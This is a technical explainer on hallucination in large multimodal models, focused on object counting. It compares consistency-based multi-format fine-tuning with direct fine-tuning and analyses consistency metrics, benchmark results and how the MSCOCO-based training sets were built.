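# Consistency-based fine-tuning against hallucination in large multimodal models, compared with direct task fine-tuning

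## Hallucination, fine-tuning and the forms a question can take

A large multimodal model is a language model that takes both images and text as input. Such models caption photographs, read charts and answer questions about pictures. Researchers also call them vision-language models, LVLMs or MLLMs. Their answers sometimes contradict the image, which is called *hallucination*. A common remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an already capable model further on a fairly small set of images, questions and correct answers.

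Someone who needs a model to count objects can fine-tune it on counting questions alone or on several kinds of question about the same objects. The second approach, called consistency-based fine-tuning, teaches the model to give answers that fit together, such as "three" to "how many dogs?" and "yes" to "are there three dogs?" The hope is that such a model's answers will also match the image more often. This is plausible but far from certain, since consistent answers can all be wrong.

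### How an image reaches the language model

Most open models have three parts. The *vision encoder* is a neural network that divides the picture into small square patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each patch. An image 336 pixels on a side, with patches 14 pixels on a side, gives 24 × 24 = 576 vectors. The *connector* converts these into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for text, where each token (a word or piece of a word) has one vector. The converted vectors, called "image tokens", join the text tokens in one sequence, usually ahead of the question. The *language model* processes the whole sequence and produces the answer one token at a time.

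*Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a survey by Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), describes two designs of connector. A projection connector, as in the open model LLaVA, passes every patch vector through one or a few simple layers, so 576 input vectors produce 576 output vectors. A query-based connector, as in InstructBLIP, has a fixed set of learned vectors, each of which collects information from all the patches. Some models have no separate encoder. Fuyu-8B, for example, sends raw patches through a single linear layer into the language model.

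None of these parts is dedicated to listing or counting objects. The model answers "3" because "3" was the most probable next token given the image tokens and the question. It computes each answer separately, and nothing in the architecture forces two answers about the same picture to be consistent.

### What counts as a hallucination

Bai and colleagues sort hallucinations by what the model gets wrong:

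- **Objects.** The model reports something that is not in the picture. In a test from *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered yes to a question about a teddy bear in a bedroom that had none, probably because beds and teddy bears so often go together.
- **Attributes.** The object is there, but its description is wrong. Bai and colleagues give the example of a model that called blossoms pink when they were another color.
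- **Relations.** The objects and their attributes are right, but their arrangement is wrong. Gemini 3 Pro placed a mesh fence behind some bears when it stood in front of them.
- **Numbers.** The model gives the wrong count of an object that is present. Zhang, Zhang and Wan (2024), in *Quantity Matters*, show a picture of one motorcycle in which the model counted two.

Counting errors have no settled place among the types of hallucination. Bai and colleagues classify counting under attributes, and *Beyond Seeing* (2026) still uses only the labels object, attribute and relationship. Zhang and colleagues use a separate term, number hallucination, for cases where an image contains $n_c$ objects of kind $c$ and the model reports $n' \neq n_c$. This definition covers omissions, such as reporting three people when there are four. Bai and colleagues note that the field mostly ignores omissions because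 human judges mind them less than invented objects.

*HalluScope* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead distinguishes errors of perception from errors of reasoning. A wrong count of dogs could be either. The model may have missed one behind a bicycle, or it may have detected them all and still produced the wrong total.

### One fact, four questions

Imagine a photograph of three dogs and one bicycle. A tester can ask about the number of dogs in at least four formats:

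| Format | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open count | How many dogs are there in this picture? | 3 |
| Yes/no | There are three dogs in this picture, is that correct? | Yes |
| Multiple choice | How many dogs are there: (a) 2, (b) 3, (c) 4 or (d) 5? | (b) |
| Comparison | Are there more dogs than bicycles in this picture? | Yes |

The formats require different amounts of knowledge. A model that can count both the dogs and the bicycles can answer all four questions, but one that miscounts the dogs as two will still get the comparison right and correctly reject a claim that there are four. Random guessing also gets half of the yes/no questions right, but only a quarter of the four-way choices.

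Yes/no questions are also weak tests because models lean toward yes. Bai and colleagues trace this to training data made up mostly of questions whose premises are true. *FINER* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias using questions at seven levels of detail. Each question contained exactly one false element, so the right answer was always no. The open model InternVL3.5-14B answered about 80% of the simplest questions correctly, but only about 20% of the most detailed, which placed the false element among several true ones. The main benchmark therefore uses multiple-choice questions with five options and gives credit only when the model also correctly answers a matching question without the false element. This lowers the expected score from guessing to 1/5 × 1/5, or 4%.

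Zhang and colleagues preferred the open count as their main test, partly for this reason and partly because it shows the size of an error. Mistaking four cats for three is a much smaller error than mistaking them for ten, but a yes/no score counts each as one wrong answer. With open counts, a tester can report the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the model's number and the true one.

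### Where the models of late 2026 stand

The best models now count correctly about nine times in ten on photographs with a moderate number of objects. In the November 19, 2026 update of *Object Counting Benchmark*, by the computer-vision company Roboflow, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 92.8% when allowed to reason at length. With little reasoning, Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 92.3%, Gemini 4 Carbon 90.1% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol 88.3%. The questions resemble commercial work, such as counting the capsules left in a blister pack. Single-run scores move in steps of about 1.35 points, which implies that the test has about 74 questions. The order of the leaders therefore means little, since the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon is two questions.

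Models count less accurately as the number of objects grows. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models from slightly earlier in the year, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.5. All were close to perfect on three or four black dots, but the largest number of dots that a model could count with at least 80% accuracy was 3 for Grok 4.20, 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 150 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Photographs were harder than dots for all of them. When the models answered directly with a number, the best score was 92% on pictures of 2 to 10 objects and 52% on pictures of 8 to 80. On pictures with more than 60 objects, even the strongest models were right only about a fifth of the time, and they mostly counted too few.

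Average errors can hide this pattern. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) reports a mean absolute error of 4.4 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 6.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 8.6 for GPT-5.4. On a second measure, which weights large errors more heavily by squaring them before averaging, Gemini scored 23.7 and Claude 19.9. Gemini's errors were therefore smaller on average, but its worst ones were probably larger than Claude's.

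The form of the question still matters for recent models. *HoloCount* (Deng, Qiao and Wan, 2026) tested more than 20 models on 2,480 counting questions of 20 types. Qwen3.5-27B answered 90.7% of plain counting questions correctly, but only 76.0% of questions of the form "how many more apples than oranges?" InternVL3.5-38B's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 35.0%. Some drop is inevitable because the second kind of question requires two correct counts. If each count succeeded independently at the plain rate, Qwen would get both right 82% of the time and InternVL 64%. Needing two counts could therefore explain most of Qwen's drop but only about a third of InternVL's. This calculation is rough because the two kinds of question used different images.

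The results were stranger when Deng and colleagues asked models to count objects that were not in the picture. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered zero only 55.2% of the time, the lowest score of any model tested, while the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B scored 96.4%. Deng and colleagues suspect that training for detailed description makes strong models less likely to answer zero, but they did not test this, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, another strong model, scored 97.2%. Zhang and colleagues left absent objects out of their 2024 dataset, partly because LLaVA already answered 95% of such questions correctly. Their test was easier, though, because they picked the absent objects at random, whereas Deng and colleagues included ones that would suit the scene. Even so, it no longer looks safe to leave absent objects out of a dataset.

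The available scores for hallucination outside counting are for somewhat older models. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), which tests for object hallucination across several images, reports scores of 64.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 63.1% for GPT-5, against an average of 36.1% for 29 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 49.6% on "what" questions with a false premise, the hardest part of the benchmark by Xiao and colleagues. Gemini 4, GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 may well do better, as newer models have done on counting.

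Small open models, the ones researchers usually fine-tune, have also improved. In a test by Jin and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 68.8% of questions correctly, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models Zhang and colleagues studied in 2024, answered 33.0% correctly. A training method that helped a model as weak as LLaVA-1.5-7B might help a better one less, or might help with different errors.

### Two ways to fine-tune

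As Bai and colleagues outline, developers usually train a three-part model in two stages. First, they freeze the vision encoder and the language model, leaving their parameters unchanged, and train only the connector on a very large number of captioned images from the web. In the second stage, called instruction tuning, they also update the language model, using images paired with instructions and good responses. Fine-tuning for a particular task continues this training on examples of that task.

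The standard method is *supervised fine-tuning*. For each image and question $q$ with correct answer $a$, training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(a_t \mid \text{image}, q, a_{<t})$$

where $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the correct answer and $a_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. If the model gives the correct answer "3" a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61; at a probability of 0.8 it is 0.22. Only the probability of the correct token enters the formula. A model that leans toward 2 and a model that leans toward 10 therefore incur the same loss, as long as both give "3" the same probability. The loss also treats each question on its own. If the training set contains both "how many dogs?" and "are there three dogs?", each example pushes its own answer toward the truth, and no term checks whether the two answers agree.

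Trainers also decide which parameters to update. They can retrain the whole language model or use LoRA, which freezes an existing weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction $BA$ to add to it. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Jin and colleagues used LoRA for their supervised stage. If the encoder is frozen and its vectors blur two overlapping dogs into one, training the later parts won't reliably recover the second dog. But the encoder may often be fine. Jia and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which the visual features contained the right count but the model misread it at the output.

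Suppose the open count is the *primary task*, the only format in which people will use the model. *Direct fine-tuning* trains only on correct answers to open counts. *Multi-format fine-tuning* adds correct answers to yes/no questions, comparisons or other formats about the same images, using the same loss. A trainer can also add an *agreement objective*, a loss or reward that depends on whether the model's answers to related questions agree. Consistency-based fine-tuning includes both multi-format fine-tuning and training with an agreement objective.

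Zhang and colleagues reported that training on several question formats reduced hallucinations on the primary task more than direct fine-tuning did, with an average advantage of about 8%, even though every example in direct fine-tuning is practice for that task. The reason is unclear. Adding two more questions about each object triples the number of training examples unless someone trims the set, so a gain could come from agreement between the answers, from the variety of the questions, or simply from more training.

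## Measuring whether a model's answers agree

Before training any model, Zhang and colleagues measured how often four open models gave contradictory answers about the same picture. They measured two kinds of agreement. *Inner consistency* is agreement between answers to questions that share a format but differ in a detail, such as the number stated in a yes/no question. A model lacks it if it answers yes to both "there are two dogs" and "there are three dogs". *Outer consistency* is agreement between the answer to the primary task, here an open counting question, and an answer in another format. For example, a model that counts three dogs should not answer no to "there are three dogs, is that correct?"

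The models always gave their most probable answer, so none of the contradictions came from random sampling.

### Contradictory answers about counts

One version of the yes/no question stated the true count, and another stated the model's own earlier answer to the open question. A mixed version stated the true count half the time and a nearby number otherwise. The table shows how often each model answered yes.

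| Model | True count | Model's own count | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.9% | 84.3% | 60.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.5% | 92.0% | 65.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.2% | 94.8% | 98.4% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 75.1% | 74.2% | 63.9% |

Zhang and colleagues compared models' answers about the true count with their answers about the model's own count, and found that models said yes to contradictory counts in 41% of cases, against the 25% expected from random answering. But random answering is a poor baseline here, because three of the four models answered yes to 60–66% of the mixed questions. A model that said yes at that rate regardless of the picture would say yes to both questions 36–43% of the time. The lean toward yes could therefore account for the whole 41%, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the models can count.

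LLaVA-1.5-7B's yes/no answers carried some information. The table implies that it accepted about 46% of the false counts and 75% of the true ones. InstructBLIP accepted about 98% of the false counts and 99% of the true ones, so its answers barely distinguished between them.

The column for the model's own count measures outer consistency. InstructBLIP rejected its own counts 5% of the time, compared with an average of 16.5% for the other three models. It is the most consistent of the four on this measure because it answered yes to nearly everything.

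Zhang and colleagues worded comparison questions in two ways. One asked which of two objects was more numerous, and the other listed the three possible answers as lettered options. They asked each question twice, swapping the order of the objects the second time. The two answers contradicted each other about 25% of the time with the first wording and about 80% with the lettered options. The lettered result is worse than chance, since a model choosing randomly among three answers would contradict itself 67% of the time. Habitually choosing the same letter would explain this. In one example, MiniGPT-v2 chose B both times, although B meant "more bicycles than dogs" the first time and "more dogs than bicycles" the second.

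The comparisons agreed with the model's own open counts in only 32% of cases, while random answers would agree in about 33%. They were correct somewhat more often, between 37% and 48% of the time depending on the model and wording. The models therefore seem unlikely to have answered comparisons by counting both kinds of object and comparing the totals.

### What a contradiction proves

If two answers about the same picture contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the error rates on two questions, and let $d$ be the share of pictures on which the answers contradict each other. Every contradiction uses up at least one error, so

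$$e_1 + e_2 \geq d.$$

This lower bound on the error rate is useful because a tester can measure $d$ without knowing any correct answers, but it can be far below the true rate. When swapping the objects changed 25% of the comparison answers, the error rates for the two orders had to average at least 12.5%, and the actual rates were between 52% and 62%. In the lettered format, the 80% disagreement guarantees an average error rate of at least 40%, and the actual rates were between 56% and 63%.

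Two answers can agree and both be wrong. Suppose a model answers one question correctly on 60% of pictures and another on 70% of them. Both answers are correct on at most 60% of pictures and at least 30%, since 60% and 70% add up to 30 points more than 100%. If success on one question were independent of success on the other, both answers would be correct on 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of pictures.

Now suppose that the questions are equivalent and have only two possible answers each, so that two wrong answers always agree. Then the same accuracies allow very different rates of agreement:

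| How the correct answers overlap | Both correct | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Independently | 42% | 12% | 54% |
| As much as possible | 60% | 30% | 90% |

A model could move from the second row to the third without answering any more questions correctly, if its errors fell on the same pictures. A rise in agreement after training is therefore evidence of fewer hallucinations only if accuracy also rises.

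### Agreement in practice

Results on ConBench, an early general benchmark, suggest that agreement and accuracy usually go together. In *Unveiling the Tapestry of Consistency in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) collected 1,000 images and wrote three questions about the same fact in each image: one true/false, one multiple-choice and one short-answer. They also asked models for a caption. A model earned a point only if it answered all three questions correctly. The best of 14 models, Qwen-VL-Max, scored 37.0%, and LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 16.6%.

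GPT-4o's accuracy varied widely with the question format. On the basic perception questions, it answered 89.2% of the true/false questions correctly, 79.4% of the multiple-choice questions and 64.4% of the short-answer questions. It got all three right on 55.0% of the images. That is about halfway between the 46% expected if its successes in the three formats were independent and the maximum possible of 64.4%.

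Across the 14 models, accuracy in each format correlated strongly with how often the answers matched the model's own caption, with coefficients between 0.87 and 0.95. Models gave the same wrong answer to the multiple-choice and short-answer questions in at most 0.5% of cases. On that evidence, a tester could reasonably treat agreement as a sign of correctness.

But the result depends on how many wrong answers are possible. Two wrong short answers seldom agree, whereas two wrong answers to equivalent yes/no questions always do. *ConVBench*, a benchmark of 686 images with two logically equivalent questions each, is closer to the yes/no case. In *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train a model on pairs of this kind and score the ConVBench pairs in two ways. *Consistency* is the share of pairs in which both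 answers are correct or both are wrong, and *robust accuracy* is the share in which both are correct.

The small open model DeepSeek-VL2-tiny scored 62.1% for consistency and 4.4% for robust accuracy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost the same consistency, 62.2%, but a robust accuracy of 45.9%. On the complex counting questions, which involve things like mirrors and hidden objects, DeepSeek-VL2-tiny scored 66% for consistency and 0% for robust accuracy, so both answers were wrong in every consistent pair.

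DeepSeek-VL2-tiny did worse than poor visual perception alone would explain. Most of the questions have two possible answers, so a model that guessed would score about 50% for consistency and 25% for robust accuracy. DeepSeek-VL2-tiny's two scores imply that it answered only about 23% of individual questions correctly, well below chance, which the consistency score alone would not have shown. Perhaps it often replied in an unexpected form. Jing and colleagues compare answers by string matching during training, and if they score the benchmark the same way, a correct reply in the wrong form would count as an error.

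Stronger models can also agree with themselves and be wrong. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on optical illusions by asking pairs of opposite questions, such as whether two lines were the same length and whether they were different. GPT-5 gave opposite answers in 92.3% of pairs, with both answers right in 61.2% of all pairs and both wrong in the other 31.1%. The much weaker Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the same answer to both questions in 46.8% of pairs, for instance answering no to both "same" and "different".

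*BLEnD-Vis* (2025) found a gap of similar size in questions about everyday culture. Models' choices matched between the text and image versions of a question in 62.5% of cases on average, but both were correct in only 42.2%. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that, even without images, language models sometimes repeat the same wrong answer every time they are sampled, and that such errors stay as common or become more common as models grow.

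Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, worked out how much agreement a tester should require. They drew each of 1,050 charts in eight styles, asked three open models the same question about every version, and took the most common answer. Suppose that no single wrong answer ever makes up more than $1/L$ of all the wrong answers. Then, apart from sampling noise, a wrong answer's share of the eight is at most $1/L$, so any answer with a larger share is right. With $L = 2$, the tester needs more than 50% agreement. With $L = 1$, all the errors land on one wrong answer, so even unanimous agreement is not evidence that the answer is right.

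When the most common answer was wrong, the median $L$ was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. That corresponds to a threshold of 67–75%, but half the cases had a smaller $L$ and would need a higher threshold. Estimating $L$ also requires knowing the correct answers. Agreement was still a good signal in practice. If a tester picked one chart where the most common answer was right and one where it was wrong, agreement was higher on the first 86–91% of the time.

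Models tend to undercount crowds, so several questions about one crowd could easily produce the same wrong number. The answers would then agree even though they were wrong.

### The blind spot of consistency checks

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, proved which errors a check of this kind must miss. They represent a mistake as a function $e$ that turns the true answer $a$ into the model's answer $e(a)$, and they assume the mistake is systematic, so the same function applies every time. If a tester redraws a chart in different colors, the true answer is still $a$ and the model gives $e(a)$ again. The two answers agree whatever $e$ is, so redrawing cannot reveal any systematic error.

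The alternative is to change the data so that the correct answer changes by a known rule $\varphi$, such as doubling. The tester takes the model's first answer, applies the rule to get $\varphi(e(a))$, and compares this with the model's answer about the edited picture, $e(\varphi(a))$. No answer key is needed. The error escapes exactly when

$$e(\varphi(a)) = \varphi(e(a)),$$

that is, when making the error and then the edit gives the same result as making the edit and then the error. Redrawing is the special case in which $\varphi$ leaves the answer alone, and then the equation always holds.

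A model that always counts one dog too few reports two dogs when there are three. If the tester adds a dog, the model's answer should rise by one. It rises from two to three, so the test misses the error. If the tester instead doubles the original three dogs to six, the answer should double from two to four. The model reports five, so the test detects the error.

More generally, an error may multiply the answer $a$ by $\alpha$ and add $\beta$, giving $e(a) = \alpha a + \beta$. Multiplying the data by $c$ leaves a gap of $\beta(1-c)$ between the two sides of the equation, which reveals every error with a nonzero $\beta$. Adding $\delta$ leaves a gap of $\delta(\alpha-1)$, which reveals every error in which $\alpha$ differs from 1. A tester who makes both edits will therefore catch every error of this form.

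Mixed-up labels are harder to catch. If a model always confuses the bars for France and Spain, swapping those two labels does not expose the error. Of the 720 ways to permute six labels, 48 go undetected when two labels are swapped, but only 6 go undetected under a rotation, which moves every label one place along. On 150 charts with six labels, the swap flagged 5.3% of cases and the rotation 44.0%. Khanbayov and Kurban regard this eightfold improvement as a match with the ratio of 48 to 6. The match seems coincidental, since that ratio compares the errors each edit would miss, while the experiment measured the errors caught. The experiment does support the simpler prediction that rotation catches more.

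They also tested the theory on 97 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-7B that had stayed the same in at least three quarters of the redrawings, so a consistency check would have classed them as reliable. Multiplying the data exposed 57 of the 64 errors to which that edit applied, and adding a constant exposed 48 of 64. Swapping labels exposed only 2 of 31, and changing the axis range, which should not affect the answer, exposed 13 of 97. The order was as predicted, and the difference between numerical edits and the others also appeared in two other models.

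The earlier errors were chosen for their stability, so it was somewhat circular to find that a cosmetic change seldom exposed them. Khanbayov and Kurban therefore sorted by hand another 200 wrong answers, chosen without using stability. About three quarters had the multiply-and-add form, and the edits caught 92.1% of those. The rest were label errors, and the edits caught 29.8% of them.

The assumptions limit what carries over to photographs. Real mistakes may depend on the particular picture, so a model that misses one of three dogs won't necessarily miss one of six. Edits can also make a question easier or harder, and two of the five kinds of edit made the charts easier to read. Adding a realistic dog to a photograph is also harder than editing a chart's data.

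Comparing answers across question formats also misses errors that the model makes consistently. If a picture shows three dogs and the model misses the one behind the bicycle, it can answer "two" to an open question about the number of dogs, accept a statement that there are two and reject a statement that there are three. These answers agree with each other, and more questions about the unchanged picture won't expose the error as long as the model answers as if there were two dogs.

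### Does inconsistency cause hallucination?

Zhang and colleagues describe inconsistency as a potential cause of number hallucination and, after their training experiment, as a probable one. Taken literally, this is hard to make sense of, because the model computes each answer separately and a contradiction between two answers cannot produce the wrong count. The claim is more plausible if inconsistency is a sign of a deeper fault, such as the lack of a stable count that the model uses in every format. Training on several formats might then repair that fault.

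The main rival explanation is weak perception. A model that can barely distinguish three dogs from four will often miscount. Its answers will also change with the wording, because a slight bias toward yes or toward option B is enough to decide the answer when the model is unsure. Errors and contradictions would then increase together without either causing the other. The strong correlations in ConBench fit this explanation as well as they fit the one Zhang and colleagues prefer.

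Weak perception cannot explain everything, though. InstructBLIP's open counts were about as accurate as those of the other three models, yet its yes/no answers barely distinguished true counts from false ones. It could get some information about number from the picture but failed to use it in its yes/no answers. *Tinted Frames* (2026) isolates such cases by keeping only questions that a model answers correctly in open form. The models still got a significant share of these wrong as yes/no or multiple-choice questions, which may be related to where they direct their attention. Some of the correct open answers were probably lucky guesses, but a guess is less likely to be right when there are no options to choose from.

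Consistent errors can have different causes too. In the illusion tests, GPT-5 was right on 91.7% of the classic pictures but on only 4.5% of versions altered to reverse the correct answer. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the model recalling the textbook answer and overlooking the change. On control pictures without the pattern that creates the illusion, the same alteration lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 96.6% to 52.2%, so ordinary difficulty in seeing the change could explain about half of the original drop. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy dropped much less with the illusion than without it, which Sun and colleagues take as a sign of weak vision.

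Sun and colleagues then told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points on the altered pictures and fell by 84 points on the originals. They conclude that GPT-5 can detect the change once it stops relying on memory. But a model that merely switched its default answer from "same" to "different" would produce a similar pattern.

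The most direct test is to raise agreement and see whether accuracy rises too. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own most common answers, without giving it the correct answers. On chart types not used in training, agreement rose in all five runs, but the accuracy of the most common answer fell by 10 to 27 points. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos had reported gains from a similar method on natural images, so this kind of training does not always lower accuracy. Still, the chart results suggest that inconsistency itself was not what made the answers wrong, since reducing it did not help.

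Zhang and colleagues trained on correct answers in every format, which is a very different intervention. This training could help a model perceive quantity better or correct its bias toward answering yes, and either change would make its answers both more accurate and more consistent.

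## Building the two training sets from the same annotations

Zhang and colleagues built all their training sets from one collection of labeled photographs, so direct and multi-format fine-tuning used the same pictures and true counts. The sets differ in size, in how the questions are worded, and in how much of each answer a model can work out from the text alone.

### From boxes to counts

The photographs come from MSCOCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with hand-drawn object outlines. The 2014 release has 82,783 training images and covers 80 kinds of object. According to *Microsoft COCO* (2014), the paper that introduced the dataset, eight crowd workers per image marked which kinds of object were present, eight put a cross on every instance, and one worker traced each outline. An object's box is the smallest rectangle that contains its outline.

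Counting the boxes with a given label gives the true count. If an image has $m$ boxes with labels $c_1, \dots, c_m$, the number of objects of kind $o$ is

$$n_o = \sum_{k=1}^{m} I[c_k = o],$$

where $I$ is 1 if the label matches and 0 if it does not. Each image yields one triple of image, object and count for every kind of object in it. A photograph of three dogs and one bicycle yields (photo, dog, 3) and (photo, bicycle, 1). The training images yield 233,000 triples, about 2.8 per image, and none has a count of zero.

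This method can miscount objects in dense scenes. After outlining 10 to 15 objects of one kind, the MSCOCO workers covered the rest with a single "crowd" segment. A truckload of bananas might therefore have twelve boxes for individual bananas and one for the other two hundred. The formula makes no exception for crowd segments. The "true" number of bananas would be 13 if the crowd segment counted as a box and 12 if it were left out. Either label would teach the model to undercount objects in dense scenes, which models already do. Deleting the whole triple avoids this but leaves even fewer examples with large counts.

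### One photograph in three formats

The Direct set asks one open question per triple. Format I puts a claim about the number in front of the open question, and format II puts a comparison in front of two open questions. For the dogs and the bicycle, the examples look like this:

| Format | Prompt | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | How many dogs are there in this picture? Answer in a single number. | 3 |
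| I, true claim | There are 3 dogs in this picture, is that correct? How many dogs are there in this picture? | Yes. 3. |
| I, false claim | There are 4 dogs in this picture, is that correct? How many dogs are there in this picture? | No. 3. |
| II | Which object is more in this picture, dog or bicycle? How many dogs are there in this picture? How many bicycles are there in this picture? | Dog. 3. 1. |

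Zhang and colleagues give a rule for choosing the claimed number only for their mixed yes/no test, where it is the true count half the time and a random nearby number otherwise. They may well have used the same rule for training. A nearby number makes the question useful because a model can reject a number far from the true count, such as "40 dogs", without counting. The random draw must leave out the true count, or more than half the claims would be true. InstructBLIP's test scores suggest that the draw does leave it out. The model said yes to 98.4% of the mixed claims and answered 51.3% of all the mixed claims correctly, which is possible only if between 49.7% and 52.9% of the claims were true.

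Each triple appears in format I with only one claim, so the model is never trained on both "two dogs?" and "three dogs?" for the same photograph. Any improvement in inner consistency must therefore be indirect. The combined set, I+II, also contains no Direct examples, so a model trained on it has not seen the exact test prompt, which asks for a single number, before the test. This puts it at a disadvantage compared with a model trained on the Direct set.

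Training on any of these sets except Direct is multi-format fine-tuning, with no agreement objective.

### Sizes and training settings

Format II uses a random selection of 100,000 examples. Because each one asks for two counts, the number of examples understates how much counting practice the sets contain:

| Training set | Examples | Counts in the target answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 233,000 | 233,000 |
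| Format I | 233,000 | 233,000 |
| Format II | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| I+II | 333,000 | 433,000 |

The combined set has 43% more examples than the Direct set and 86% more counts. Zhang and colleagues trained on each set for three epochs (passes through the data), so at the same batch size the combined set also produced 43% more parameter updates. The experiment has no size-matched control. A larger Direct set would have needed more images or repeated questions, because the 233,000 triples are all that these rules can produce from the training images.

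They froze the vision encoder and the language model and trained only the connector, which is a two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5-7B and a single linear layer in MiniGPT-v2. InstructBLIP has a larger, query-based connector, but they trained only the linear layer after it, because in a trial with the Direct set this worked better than training the whole connector. That choice, if anything, favors direct fine-tuning. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was $10^{-5}$ throughout. Batch sizes were 16 for LLaVA, 8 for InstructBLIP and 24 for MiniGPT-v2, and each run took 18 to 30 hours.

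Every run used the same random seed, 42, which fixes chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. A different seed would have given somewhat different scores, but with only one run per setting, the size of that variation is unknown.

Training so few parameters is still common. In *Why MLLMs Struggle to Count*, Che, Quan and colleagues (2026) improved counting in Qwen3-VL-8B by training only its connector and some small added modules, about 0.5% of all parameters. They used a learning rate five times as high and trained for one epoch. Their added modules mix information between neighboring patches, which LLaVA's connector cannot do because it handles each patch separately.

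### A balanced test and an unbalanced training set

Most kinds of object in a photograph appear only once. Before any balancing, a model could have got about 68% of the counting questions right by always answering "1".

Zhang and colleagues therefore balanced the test set with a procedure they call double k-uniform sampling. They shuffled the triples from MSCOCO's validation images and went through them one at a time, keeping a tally for each combination of object and count, such as "dog, 3". Once a combination had $k = 50$ examples, they skipped any further ones. This left 20,200 questions. The answer 1 accounts for 4,000 of them (19.8%), or 50 for each of the 80 kinds of object. Larger counts had too few images to reach 50 for every object, so the answer 5 makes up 8.0% of the test and the answer 9 makes up 3.1%. Counts of 10 or more together make up 8.8%, and the F-scores treat them as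 one class.

They left the training set unbalanced to avoid bias and to keep as much data as possible. If the 40,504 validation images yield triples at the same rate as the training images, the sampling kept about 18% of the validation triples. Sampling the training set the same way, with the cap doubled to suit its size, would leave about 41,000 of the 233,000 examples. Many of the lost examples would show a single object, though, and those are probably the least useful for learning to count.

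It is harder to see how leaving the data unbalanced avoids bias. If the training images resemble the validation images, the answer is 1 about two thirds of the time in training but only a fifth of the time in the test. Learning to answer "1" when unsure would therefore improve a model's results in training and worsen them in the test. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the many small counts made models trained on format I more likely to give small numbers.

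*Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes the opposite choice, a training set of only 1,000 counting examples in which counts from 2 to 10, the test's range, are about equally common. Large counts can remain harder even when the training data is balanced. Che and colleagues trained a small vision transformer, the usual type of vision encoder, on drawings of polygons in which every count was equally common. Over three runs, it averaged 97.7% accuracy on counts of 1 to 3 and 80.6% on counts of 4 to 10.

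### A count the model can copy

Format I appears to have a weakness that Zhang and colleagues did not test for. It follows from the way language models learn. During training, a model predicts each token of the target with the correct earlier tokens in view, an arrangement called teacher forcing. Let $x$ be the image, $q_m$ the prompt that claims the number $m$, $v$ the correct verdict (yes or no) and $n$ the true count. Leaving out punctuation, the loss for one example is

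$$L = -\log p_\theta(v \mid x, q_m) - \log p_\theta(n \mid x, q_m, v).$$

When the verdict is "Yes", $n$ equals $m$, which is already in the prompt, so the model can reduce the second term to zero by copying it, whatever the image shows. When the verdict is "No", copying fails, but few candidates remain. If false claims are always off by one, rejecting "4" leaves only 3 and 5. The Direct prompt contains no number to copy.

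If half the claims in training are true, as in the mixed test, about half of the 233,000 counts in format I give the model no practice in getting a number from a picture. The model still needs the picture to judge a claim, since it must tell three dogs from four. Format I therefore makes the model do much of the visual work for the verdict instead of the count, although the test requires a count.

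The language model can presumably already copy a number from its prompt, so the right count after "Yes" has a high probability from the start. If the language model is frozen, the main problem is probably that the count then gives the connector almost no training signal. If the language model is also trained, it could become more likely to copy.

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, demonstrated a more damaging version of this shortcut, which they named the Clever Hans cheat after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Their models had to write out the path from the center of a star-shaped graph to a given end point. During training, the models saw the correct path so far, so they learned to find each later step by looking up an edge but never learned to choose the first step. Format I shouldn't fail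 this badly, because its verdict depends only on the picture and the claim, while the first step in the graph requires planning ahead.

A model can also learn a shortcut for the verdict, because the counts are so unbalanced. Suppose half the claims are true, 68% of the true counts are 1, and false claims are off by exactly one and never claim zero. A model that accepts every claim of one object and rejects all others would then get 76–84% of the verdicts right without looking at any image, compared with 50% for a model that always says yes. It would be right whenever the true count is 1, because the claim is then either a true "one" or a false "two", and in a quarter to a half of the other cases. To prevent this, a trainer can choose the claims so that each claimed number is true as often as it is false.

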